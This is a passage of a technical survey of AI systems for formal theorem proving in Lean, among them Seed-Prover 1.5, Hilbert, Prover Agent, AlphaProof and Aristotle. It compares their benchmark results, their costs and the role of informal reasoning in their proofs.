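Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days of compute per problem. It failed on A5. B1 took the longest, although the first problem in each half is usually among the easiest for people.

Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved the same five IMO 2025 problems as Seed-Prover, in at most 16.5 hours each. Problem 3 took five hours instead of three days. The team ran more searches in parallel to save time, but compute use, at about 20 H20-days per problem, was still close to that of Seed-Prover's medium setting. ByteDance Seed describes all five solutions as Lean proofs, but the paper credits problem 2 to Seed-Geometry.

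Jiangjie Chen and colleagues write that data leakage is impossible for both competitions. This is convincing for the Putnam problems, which were only days old when the paper appeared. But the IMO problems and ByteDance's own Lean proofs of them had been public since July, so the claim about the IMO would need support from the dates of the training data.

The team also tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on problems from a well-known collection of Paul Erdős's questions and lists 15 that it solved. They caution that these are relatively simple, and that in other cases the system proved a trivial version because someone had formalized the problem incorrectly. They conclude that the system is still some distance from helping with important open problems. Research usually depends on results scattered across many papers, whereas competition problems don't depend on any particular paper. Much of the necessary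 theory is also missing from Mathlib.

### Is formal proving still worth pursuing?

Jiangjie Chen and colleagues raise this question in their introduction. Informal provers had become both capable and fairly rigorous. DeepSeek-Math-V2, which writes proofs in prose, had scored nearly perfectly on the 2024 Putnam. Google DeepMind's formal prover AlphaProof had used a great deal of compute to solve only 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. Formal proofs are also much longer, and ByteDance Seed cites a rule of thumb that one line of ordinary mathematics becomes 4 to 10 lines of code.

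They answer that formal proving remains worthwhile, mainly because Lean's proof checking lets a model practise on a large scale and learn from the results. The agentic prover's gains support this argument, but the sketch model shows the argument's limits, since the team had to rely on a language model to judge whether a plan was good.

Trust is another reason, and it has become more important as proofs have grown. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to check, instead of a conventional proof. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the result.

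### Seed-Prover in 2026

ByteDance has since used Seed-Prover to formalize mathematics that people had already proved. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects difficult theorems, preferably with a published informal proof, and checks submissions with a tool called comparator. In June 2026, it listed a Seed-Prover entry for the Liouville–Arnold theorem, a result from classical mechanics. The formal statement concerns an integrable system with n conserved quantities. If fixing their values leaves a compact and connected set of states, that set has the shape of an n-dimensional torus.

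A much larger project followed in September. According to Sina Tech's *校企联合完成三维粘性挂谷猜想形式化验证* (2026), ByteDance and a team led by Shaoming Guo of Nankai University formalized the sticky Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The formalization has about 1.8 million lines of Lean, of which Seed-Prover wrote about 90%. Many agents worked in parallel, and Guo's team was responsible for the mathematics and wrote some of the code.

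*Numina Fuse* (2026) describes another group's formalization of the full three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which states that a compact Kakeya set must have dimension three. The main theorem originally assumed one estimate that the group had not formalized. The ByteDance and Nankai code proves that estimate, so the combined theorem no longer needs the assumption.

For this project, Seed-Prover used a new base model that Sina Tech calls Seed-Evolving. The article gives no details of the model's training, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from general ability or from further training in Lean. The task also differed from a competition problem because the main argument already existed, and the difficulty was in translating it and filling in an enormous number of details.

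Across these versions, ByteDance has given general-purpose models more of the work. In July 2025, one suggested answers to the IMO problems, and by December a model developed from another wrote complete informal proofs and judged whether lemmas were true. The system still needs a prover that can turn those lemmas into valid Lean. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) likewise describes Seed-Prover 1.5 and similar systems as relying on a capable agentic prover at their core. Formal training and tools made ByteDance's prover much stronger without a new base model. Better informal proofs probably also help a lot, but the published experiments can't separate their effect from that of the additional compute.

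## Hilbert and Prover Agent: a general-purpose model directing a specialised prover

Varambally and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, released Hilbert in September 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Hilbert follows a similar plan to Seed-Prover 1.5, which came out three months after it, but uses models that others had already trained, whereas ByteDance trained the three models in Seed-Prover 1.5 specially for that system. The Hilbert researchers could therefore replace one model and leave everything else unchanged, an experiment missing from the Seed-Prover papers.

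*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) starts from the gap between how well models prove theorems in prose and how well they prove them formally. In a human-checked evaluation by Dekoninck and colleagues, general-purpose reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose, while the best public specialised prover had formally proved about 13%. But the general-purpose models were poor at writing complete Lean proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proved only 49.1% of the much easier miniF2F test set, even with 16,384 attempts per problem.

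### The loop

Hilbert has four components. The reasoner is a general-purpose model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The prover is a specialised model, either Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion, the latter in its mode without chain of thought. The third component, Lean, checks everything they write. The fourth, the retriever, searches Mathlib by meaning, comparing a short English query with English descriptions of the library's theorems.

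A problem from the 2002 AMC shows how they work together. The task is to show that if n is a positive integer and

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n

is an integer, then n = 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts.

Hilbert starts with the cheapest option and has the prover write four complete proofs. When all four fail, the reasoner writes up to five search queries, the retriever returns the five closest theorems for each, and the reasoner keeps those that look useful. It then writes a detailed informal proof and turns that into a formal sketch. The sketch for the AMC problem depends on three facts:

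1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n = (41n + 42)/(42n)

42n divides 41n + 42

if 41n + 42 = k · 42n, then k = 1.

Given these, 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42.

Next, the reasoner rewrites each gap in the sketch as a separate theorem and replaces each `sorry` with a call to the matching theorem. DeepSeek's pipeline used a program for this step, but Varambally and colleagues found a language model more reliable. The model can also drop hypotheses that a subgoal doesn't need. Lean checks the assembled file before the new theorems are proved, which confirms that together they imply the original theorem.

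The prover now gets four attempts at each subgoal. If they all fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true and provable as stated, and Hilbert revises the sketch if the reasoner finds a fault. The prover goes first because it costs less to run and because a valid proof makes the reasoner's check unnecessary. If the subgoal seems sound, the reasoner tries to write a short Lean proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it. Hilbert abandons this step when a failed proof grows beyond 30 lines, since the subgoal probably needs splitting. As in Seed-Prover 1.5, any subgoal still unproved goes back to the planning stage as a new theorem. Hilbert repeats this up to five levels deep.

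The AMC problem needed only one round of splitting. The third fact has a short proof on paper. If k were 0, 41n + 42 would be zero, and if k were 2 or more, it would be at least 84n, which is impossible because 43n is greater than 42. The second fact is even easier on paper, because a fraction is an integer exactly when its denominator divides its numerator. Its Lean proof is the longest, mostly because it has to convert between natural numbers, integers and rational numbers.

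### Swapping the reasoner and the prover

The table gives scores on the miniF2F test set. The last three columns are for Hilbert, and the two before them are for the prover on its own.

| Prover | Alone, 4 attempts | Alone, 8,192 attempts | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 74.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 61.3% | 75.0% | – | 96.7% | 98.4% |

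Varambally and colleagues report that Hilbert gains 16 to 37 points over the provers alone, but they give the provers only four attempts per problem, while Hilbert may call its models thousands of times on a hard one. When the provers get 8,192 attempts, Hilbert's best gains are 7.0 points over Goedel-Prover-V2 and 23.4 over DeepSeek's small prover. The version of Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b scores slightly lower than Goedel-Prover-V2 alone with that many attempts.

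Changing the reasoner from Flash to Pro solves 11 more problems with Goedel-Prover-V2 and four more with DeepSeek's prover. Changing the prover has no consistent effect. On its own, Goedel-Prover-V2 outperforms DeepSeek's prover by 13 to 17 percentage points, but it solves only two more problems when paired with Pro and five fewer when paired with Flash. Varambally and colleagues conclude that the choice of reasoner matters more than the choice of prover. They report that Pro leads Flash by 3 to 4 points, but from their scores the lead is 4.5 points with Goedel-Prover-V2 and 1.7 with DeepSeek's prover.

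miniF2F is a poor place to test this, because with Pro only two or four of the 244 problems remain unsolved, and no prover could have gained much. The Flash results are less cramped, with 8 and 13 problems unsolved, and there too the stronger prover did not win. But differences of a few problems are fragile on a benchmark with as many flawed statements as Ospanov and colleagues found.

PutnamBench leaves far more room for improvement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2, Hilbert proved 462 of 660 problems, or 70.0%. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone reached 13.4% at best, using self-correction. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker reasoner, and kept the same prover, Hilbert proved 88 problems, or 13.3%, so its planning, splitting and retrieval added practically nothing to the prover's score.

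The 57-point difference exaggerates the effect of the swap, because Varambally and colleagues retried problems many times to reach 70.0% and did not record how much computation this took. They later reran both versions with a single attempt per problem, meaning one pass through the whole loop. Gemini's score fell to 55.9%, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed at 13.3%. The remaining 42.6-point gap is still the largest from any model swap discussed so far.

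However, the Hilbert paper did not swap the prover on PutnamBench, because the benchmark is expensive to run, so it has no direct test of how much a specialised prover matters on hard problems. The failures give some reason to think that it would matter. With gpt-oss-120b, 87% of Hilbert's failures came at writing the sketch, and almost none came as late as the reasoner's own attempts to prove a subgoal. With Gemini, 45% came at those attempts, after Hilbert had a usable sketch and the prover had already failed on the subgoal. A better prover could have solved some of these problems, but hardly any of the ones where gpt-oss-120b failed.

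The reasoner also has to write Lean, so a model could understand the mathematics and still fail because its sketches don't compile. As with Codex in 2022, the scores measure general mathematical ability and knowledge of the proof assistant together.

### Depth, retrieval and cost

Recursion contributes less on miniF2F than the method's name suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2, Hilbert scores about 75% without splitting problems, 98.4% when it may split them to a depth of two, 98.7% at three and 99.2% at five. The version without splitting is just the prover with four attempts, so the jump to 98.4% also reflects Gemini's planning, the retriever, the corrections and the extra computation. Going deeper than two levels solves about two more problems. The extra depth probably matters more on PutnamBench, where Hilbert's proofs average 1,454 lines and the longest exceeds 15,000,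 but Varambally and colleagues varied the depth only on miniF2F.

The same experiment included a version of Hilbert in which the reasoner did not prove subgoals itself, leaving the prover to close every gap alone. This version needed more levels of splitting but reached comparable scores, so the prover can prove small enough subgoals on competition problems of this difficulty.

Turning off the retriever reduced the number of problems solved by three with either prover, lowering the scores from 99.2% to 97.9% and from 98.4% to 97.1%. Retrieval had a clearer effect on the amount of computation. On problems that needed splitting, the version with Goedel-Prover-V2 averaged 548 calls to the reasoner with retrieval and 862 without, and the reasoner used 2.3 million tokens with retrieval and 4.0 million without. Much of the saving comes from not having to guess the names of Mathlib theorems.

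Cost also helps with the comparison that the high miniF2F scores obscure. These are averages over the problems that each version solved.

| Reasoner and prover | Calls to either model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 231 | 0.9 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 236 | 0.8 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 635 | 3.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 646 | 2.7 million |
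| gpt-oss-120b, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 22 | 0.1 million |

With Flash, Hilbert used more than three times as many tokens as with Pro and still solved fewer problems. Changing the prover barely altered the number of calls. The figures for gpt-oss-120b are low because they come from problems easy enough to need little or no splitting. The choice of prover matters at small budgets, where the version with DeepSeek's prover lags, but that version catches up as the number of calls grows.

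Hilbert's score keeps rising with more computation on both benchmarks. The hardest miniF2F problem took 22.8 million tokens with Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2. On PutnamBench, that pair averaged 24.4 million tokens and 5,352 calls per solved problem in the run with one attempt each. The median was 817 calls, so a minority of problems that needed far more calls raises the average. The token average is roughly twice what Leang and colleagues estimate for Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction, and Hilbert solved more than four times as many problems. But the average leaves out the problems Hilbert failed to solve, and many of its tokens come from a larger and more expensive model.

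### Prover Agent: lemmas before a plan

Hilbert's reasoner has to produce a complete informal proof before it can write a sketch. Prover Agent, which first appeared in 2025, is designed for problems where the model can't yet produce a complete proof. It combines an 8-billion-parameter informal reasoning model, a specialised prover of about the same size and a third small model that translates lemmas into Lean (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

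They motivate the system by reporting that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, wrote a valid Lean proof in a single attempt for only 6.0% of competition-level problems. The figure comes from a later version of *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024), where it is the share of lemmas proved, not problems. Yousefzadeh and colleagues had divided the proofs of 13 IMO problems into 1,329 lemmas. One of the easier lemmas is that if two integers have product 11, the first is ±1 or ±11.

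In prose, o3-mini proved 75.5% of the lemmas correctly, but in Lean it reached only 23.8%, even after ten rounds of error messages. Yousefzadeh and colleagues took 91 lemmas from the 1992 IMO problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved by splitting into cases. Of these, o3-mini proved 87.6% in prose and 5.5% in Lean at the first attempt. Its Lean proofs nearly always followed the same approach as its prose but often cited Mathlib theorems that don't exist. Later general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, have far exceeded these figures, even on whole problems.

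Prover Agent begins with up to 50 direct attempts, each with a new informal proof for the prover to follow. If none is valid, it takes the attempt with the fewest Lean errors and has the prover repair it up to 50 times. If the repairs also fail, the informal model proposes three lemmas, which may be steps of a proof, special cases, or facts that look useful. For instance, to show that n² + an is even for every odd a, it could help to look first at the case a = 1, which is n² + n. Prover Agent tries to prove each lemma, discards any that it can't, and returns to the original theorem with the proved ones in the prompt. This resembles Seed-Prover's use of conjectures, but with three lemmas instead of thousands.

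Baba and colleagues illustrate the idea with the theorem that n! < nⁿ⁻¹ for every n > 3. The direct attempts failed. The informal model then proposed these lemmas:

3! < 3²

nⁿ⁻¹ < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 2

n! < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 3.

Prover Agent proved the first two and failed on the third, which is nearly as hard as the theorem. With the two lemmas in view, the prover checked a few small cases, settled quickly on induction and finished the proof. Baba and colleagues credit the special case with suggesting the strategy. But the second lemma may have been more useful, since it is exactly what the induction needs:

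(n + 1)! = (n + 1) · n! < (n + 1) · nⁿ⁻¹ < (n + 1)ⁿ.

They also sorted the lemmas behind their successful proofs by use. About 42% served as subgoals with small changes, 25% were special cases that clarified the direction, another 25% supplied a technique, and 8% remained unproved. These percentages match 5, 3, 3 and 1 out of 12, so the sample may have been only 12 lemmas, or four problems with three lemmas each. That would be too few to show how often special cases help.

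### What each stage added

Baba and colleagues ran Prover Agent with two provers on the miniF2F test set and, in a third run, split the attempts between them.

| Stage reached | Total attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one attempt | 1 | 61.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Direct, no repairs | 50 | 79.9% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| With repairs | 100 | 82.0% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
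| With lemmas | 260 | 82.8% | 86.5% | 88.1% |

The lemmas, the most distinctive part of the method, solved two more problems with either prover and three more with both. Most of the benefit came before the lemmas were added, and it depended on the prover. With informal proofs to follow, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 79.9% in 50 attempts, whereas it needs 1,024 attempts to reach that rate alone. Goedel-Prover-V2 gained much less, since it proves 83.3% alone with 64 attempts. Each attempt here also includes a call to the informal model, but the reduction in attempts for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is too large for those calls to explain.

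Repairs worked only when they started from a good draft. When Baba and colleagues started from a single draft or the best of ten, instead of the best of 50, even 100 rounds of repair scored lower than fresh attempts. Fresh attempts stopped helping after about 80, and repairs then solved additional problems.

On PutnamBench, Prover Agent with Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 20 problems after 40 attempts and 25 after 110 attempts, once it had added the lemmas. The prover alone solved 22 with 128 attempts. Baba and colleagues guarded against the `apply?` fault by building each proof as a full Lean project and rejecting any that used the tactic, so the differences, though small, come from valid proofs.

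Prover Agent's results also suggest that informal reasoning helps most on Olympiad-level problems. With DeepSeek's 7B prover, Prover Agent solved 82.5% of miniF2F's competition problems, while the 671B version alone solved 73.8% with 8,192 attempts. But Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 85.0% of these problems with or without the agent, so the informal model may only be making up for what a weaker prover lacks.

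### Why splitting makes the prover less important

Baba and colleagues give a simple model of decomposition that also helps explain Hilbert's results. Suppose a proof has m steps and the prover gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability pᵐ, so the proof takes 1/pᵐ attempts on average. If the steps are separate lemmas, each takes 1/p attempts on average. With four steps and p = 0.1, the whole proof takes an average of 10,000 attempts, while the four lemmas together take 40.

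A prover that is twice as good at each step, with p = 0.2, needs 625 attempts for the whole proof, one-sixteenth as many, and 20 for the lemmas, half as many. Splitting a theorem therefore shrinks the better prover's advantage from sixteenfold to twofold. This is consistent with the two provers performing almost equally well inside Hilbert. This calculation assumes that the right steps are already known, and in Hilbert the reasoner has to find them.

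A second result concerns special cases. It treats the choice of proof strategy as a guess among several candidates and gives a lower bound on the chance that one attempt at the final proof succeeds:

r · exp(−H + I).

Here r is the lowest success rate among the strategies, H measures the initial uncertainty about which one to use, and I is the information the lemmas supply. With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, the bound is r/8. Lemmas that rule out half the strategies double it to r/4. The bound applies to any informative hint, including an informal proof, so it gives no particular reason to prefer special cases. It also assumes that the model uses the information perfectly.

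With the same loop and prover, Hilbert solved either 13% or 56% of PutnamBench problems depending on the general-purpose model, which is the most favourable evidence so far for the dependence claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.1% on miniF2F when writing whole proofs and 98.4% or more inside Hilbert. That gain need not come from specialised training, since *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) reached 95.9% with the same model and no specialised prover, by splitting problems and repairing proofs with Lean's feedback. Hilbert's prover reduced the computation needed to prove most subgoals, but on miniF2F at least, its quality mattered much less than the model giving it the subgoals and the loop connecting the two.

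## AlphaProof and Aristotle: proof search without and with an informal guide

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, searches for a proof one Lean step at a time. Unlike Hilbert, it has no informal proof to follow, which makes it the most natural counterexample to the dependence claim. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic described in 2025, also searches over Lean steps, but a language model first works out an informal proof and divides it into lemmas.

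### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the learning method Google DeepMind used to master chess, shogi and Go. In a game, AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves, a tree search explores what could follow, and the results train the network. In AlphaProof, a position is an unfinished Lean proof and a move is a tactic. According to the Ars Technica article *DeepMind’s latest*, the network has a few billion parameters. It receives a reward for every statement it proves or disproves and a penalty for every step, which encourages short proofs.

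Unlike a move in a game, a proof tactic can replace one goal with several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an induction step. According to a reader's notes on a post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), the search judges such a position by its hardest subgoal. If the base case needs one more step and the induction step needs twelve, the search treats the position as about twelve steps from the end. Averaging would make a position look promising even if one of its goals were hopeless.

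A game program can get unlimited practice by playing against itself, but a prover needs theorems to attempt. The team therefore fine-tuned Google's general-purpose model Gemini to translate problem statements from English into Lean. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, told reporters that they had translated a million statements (Axios, *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024). A press release for the method's publication in *Nature* in November 2025 gave the number of formal statements as 80 million (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). If these all came from the same million problems, each problem had about 80 Lean versions on average.

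Many of those versions must be wrong, but errors matter much less in training than in a test. In the faulty miniF2F statement, for example, a misplaced bracket turned the sum of the first n odd numbers into n² − n + 1. A prover can refute this by setting n = 2, which gives 3 instead of 4, and AlphaProof earns rewards for refutations as well as proofs. A translation that makes a problem too easy still provides some practice in Lean. So AlphaProof could learn from autoformalized statements without anyone checking that each one matched the original problem.

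### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry. People translated the six problems into formal language. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one below the threshold for a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

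AlphaProof used part of that time for further training. It generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Seed-Prover's lemma pool, by contrast, adds proved facts to the prompt without changing the model.

Problem 2 shows how a variation could help. It asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which

gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a)

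has the same value for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is (1, 1). One possible variation fixes b = 1, so that the expression becomes gcd(aⁿ + 1, a + 1). This is a + 1 when n is odd and at most 2 when n is even. It can only be constant if a + 1 is at most 2, so a = 1.

The general proof uses the same idea with ab + 1 in place of a + 1. Let m = ab + 1, which shares no factor with a or b. Then there is a power k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by m. If n is one less than a large multiple of k, m divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it divides their constant gcd. Taking n to be a large multiple of k then shows that m divides both 1 + b and 1 + a. So ab + 1 is at most a + 1 and at most b + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

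Training on the case b = 1 exposes a prover to the contrast between two kinds of exponent, but the prover still has to guess that ab + 1 is the right number to consider.

### Where language models still enter

The Lean theorem that AlphaProof proved for problem 2 states that the solution set is {(1, 1)}, so this pair had to be found before the proof began. In the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, begun by Wieser (2025), a reader asked about this step and then found the explanation in the Nature paper. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a public general-purpose model, wrote hundreds of candidate answers using Python and some worked examples. Four of the six problems needed an answer, and the candidates included the correct one each time.

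For problem 2, testing small values of a and b is enough to suggest the answer, but the answer gives no hint of ab + 1. Gemini also guessed the answer to problem 5, a combinatorics problem, but AlphaProof failed to prove it. The guesses were necessary, but the search still had to resolve the main difficulty.

General language models contributed the starting point for the proof network, the translated training problems and the candidate answers, but they didn't supply an argument for the search to follow. AlphaProof therefore doesn't use informal proofs, though it still depends on informal mathematics, because people wrote the original problems in English and a language model had to interpret them well enough to translate them. It also has the same weakness as the 2022 comparison without drafts, because a pre-trained network may already contain some mathematical reasoning even when nobody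 asks it for a plan.

Searching without an informal guide took AlphaProof a lot of computation. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists AlphaProof's PutnamBench score as 56.1%, at about 500 TPU-days per problem. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI processors. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% with 10 days on an Nvidia H20 per problem. The two processors aren't equivalent, and the figures come from a competitor, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

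Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the informal proofs, solved 55.9% of PutnamBench in a single pass per problem, almost the same score as AlphaProof. A prover can therefore reach that level without an informal plan. The comparison can't show which method is better, because Hilbert used a newer and probably much larger language model and a specialised prover that others had trained.

### A search that can read an informal proof

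To prove 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 with a single call to `nlinarith`, a search needs the number 5/28. The network has to produce this number itself while choosing a tactic, unless it can copy it from an informal proof.

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a proof search that works with or without an informal proof. The search takes Lean code with one or more gaps marked `sorry` and tries to fill them. A single language model suggests the next tactics and estimates how promising each position is. Its input includes the current Lean goal, the steps that led there and an informal proof if one is available. Lean needs only the current goal, but Harmonic found that including the earlier steps stopped the model from going in circles.

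When a tactic produces several goals, Aristotle works on the hardest first, since effort spent on the easier ones is wasted if the hardest can't be proved. The search can also try to prove the negation of each goal, which lets it abandon false claims early. This ability helped Aristotle find four false exercises in the Lean version of Terence Tao's real analysis textbook and give a counterexample to each.

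The model also reasons informally during the search. Before each action it writes a hidden chain of thought, which is longer or shorter depending on the difficulty of the goal. These thoughts aren't available to it later, so it adds comments to its Lean code, which remain visible. Early in training, the team forced the model to write comments. Later it wrote them without being forced, which the team takes as confirmation that they help the search. But Aristotle trains on proofs that its own search found, and these already contain comments. The model could keep writing comments for that reason alone, so a test with the comments removed would be more convincing.

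Aristotle's training also uses informal proofs. If a problem comes with one, a judge estimates whether the formal proof follows it, and the team discards formal proofs that don't. *DeepMind’s latest* describes no such comparison in AlphaProof's rewards and penalties.

### From an informal proof to lemmas

On hard problems, the search is part of a larger loop. A language model first writes an informal proof of the theorem. It then rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each of which should have a very short proof, and translates their statements into Lean. If Lean reports errors in the statements, the model corrects them. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then attempts the theorem with the proved lemmas available.

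If the theorem remains unproved, the model gets its list of lemmas back, each marked as proved or unproved by the search. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. It is prompted to consider whether the whole strategy is wrong, or whether the strategy is right but some steps are still too large.

The team calls this process noisy, since the informal proofs usually have gaps and some translated lemmas are wrong even after correction. The process only has to produce enough useful lemmas to make the search easier. The search can try to refute the wrong lemmas, and those that stay unproved can't affect the validity of the final proof.

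Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can train on the problem it is trying to solve. After a round of failed attempts, the team retrains the model on its attempts at the theorem and lemmas, then starts another round. A technique that worked for a lemma from one informal proof can then help with lemmas from another. Before the 2025 IMO, this retraining let Aristotle solve hard problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget.

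### Aristotle at the 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. As with AlphaProof, people translated the problem statements into Lean, and a language model with programming tools suggested the answers. A separate program, Yuclid, solved the geometry problem. For the other four, Harmonic used a search model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel, and let copies revise their lemmas several times.

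Problem 4 shows what happened to a mistake in an informal proof. In the sequences it concerns, each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before. Starting from 72, the next term is

36 + 24 + 18 = 78,

and the sequence then stays at 78, because 39 + 26 + 13 = 78. The task is to find every starting value from which such a sequence can continue forever.

Aristotle's informal proof confused three meanings of "decreasing". Aristotle wrote that a sequence becomes strictly decreasing once a term is smaller than the one before, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only by eventually becoming constant. But a constant sequence is not strictly decreasing, and no infinite sequence of positive integers can decrease strictly forever. During formalization, Aristotle kept the main idea and corrected the error, which a human grader could easily have missed.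 The comments in the finished Lean proof give the corrected argument in English.

Aristotle's formal proof of problem 1 uses an algebraic argument about permutations that leave no element in place. The problem is about lines through points in a triangular grid, and most solutions instead use the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This fact is obvious in a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Lean's requirements can therefore influence which proof a system finds, as well as how long the proof takes to write.

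These examples show that the informal part contributed ideas, but not how much it helped. The Harmonic team reports that the lemma process meaningfully improved on the search alone, but the main text gives no scores for the system with and without it. Comparing Aristotle with AlphaProof can't show how much it helped either, because they attempted different contests and Aristotle's search model was far larger.

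### Adding a planner to BFS-Prover-V2

The missing scores are available for BFS-Prover-V2, a smaller system whose models and code are public. It succeeds the step-level prover that filled the gaps in DSP+. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained it through repeated rounds of search and training on about three million formal statements, most of them machine translations of informal problems.

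A prover that trains on its own proofs tends to stop improving after a while. Xin and colleagues found that their model learned little from tactics it gave a very high probability, and that very improbable tactics were often needlessly complicated, so they kept only those in between. When progress still stalled, they used the best version to solve all the old problems again, which often gave shorter proofs, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on a strict selection of the steps. The fresh copy was worse at first but soon overtook the previous version.

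Without a planner, the 32B version proved 86.1% of the miniF2F test set. Xin and colleagues then added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests a series of `have` claims. Several copies of the prover work on the first claim together and move to the next as soon as one succeeds. If they all get stuck, Gemini revises the plan, taking into account what they have already proved. This raised the score to 95.1%, adding 22 of the 34 remaining problems. Both scores are cumulative, with no fixed number of attempts, so some of the gain may come from more search.

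The planner solved most of the problems that the search had missed, but the trained search had already solved 210 of 244 without it. For some of these, an informal argument would hardly have helped. One AIME problem defines a function on the integers by

f(n) = n − 3 if n ≥ 1000

f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) if n < 1000

and asks for f(84). People usually work out a few values below 1000, notice that they alternate between 997 and 998, and use the pattern. BFS-Prover-V2 gave Lean's simplifier the two rules and let it compute the answer, 997, in a single line. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of the same theorem has more than 2,000 lines, because it calculates one value after another.

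Xin and colleagues say a step-level prover finds such short proofs because it receives Lean's response after every tactic. This is plausible, although a whole-proof prover could have written the same line. The example also shows that good informal and formal proofs of the same theorem may have little in common.

### Gold medals without Lean

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, with proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough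 in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training in mathematical reasoning.

This was a change of method for Google DeepMind. In 2024 it had entered AlphaProof and mentioned only briefly that a natural-language system based on Gemini had also shown promise on the same problems. In the thread about the Nature paper, a user asked whether the change meant that AlphaProof's approach was worse than a general-purpose model, and whether the team had tried AlphaProof on the 2025 problems, but the thread contains no answer.

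Aristotle, OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, so we can't rank them by the number of problems they solved. Seed-Prover solved the same five, counting one it finished after the deadline. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's model had to find both answers and proofs within nine hours. The formal systems started with statements that people had translated into Lean and could use separate programs for the answers and the geometry, but they had to prove every detail in Lean.

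The proofs were also checked differently. Three former IMO winners graded the OpenAI model's proofs in what The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* describes as an internal test. The Harmonic team argues that checking a complicated proof in prose can be almost as hard as finding it. Expert graders are practical for a competition with short problems and known solutions, so this argument carries more weight for new mathematics, where graders have no known solution to compare against.

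The natural-language results show that a general-purpose model could find the ideas for these five problems without Lean. A system that formalizes such proofs therefore no longer needs its formal part to discover the main argument, at least at this level. This supports the dependence claim as a description of what had become possible by 2025. It doesn't show that Aristotle succeeded for this reason, since its informal proofs came from different models and it also relied on a trained search.

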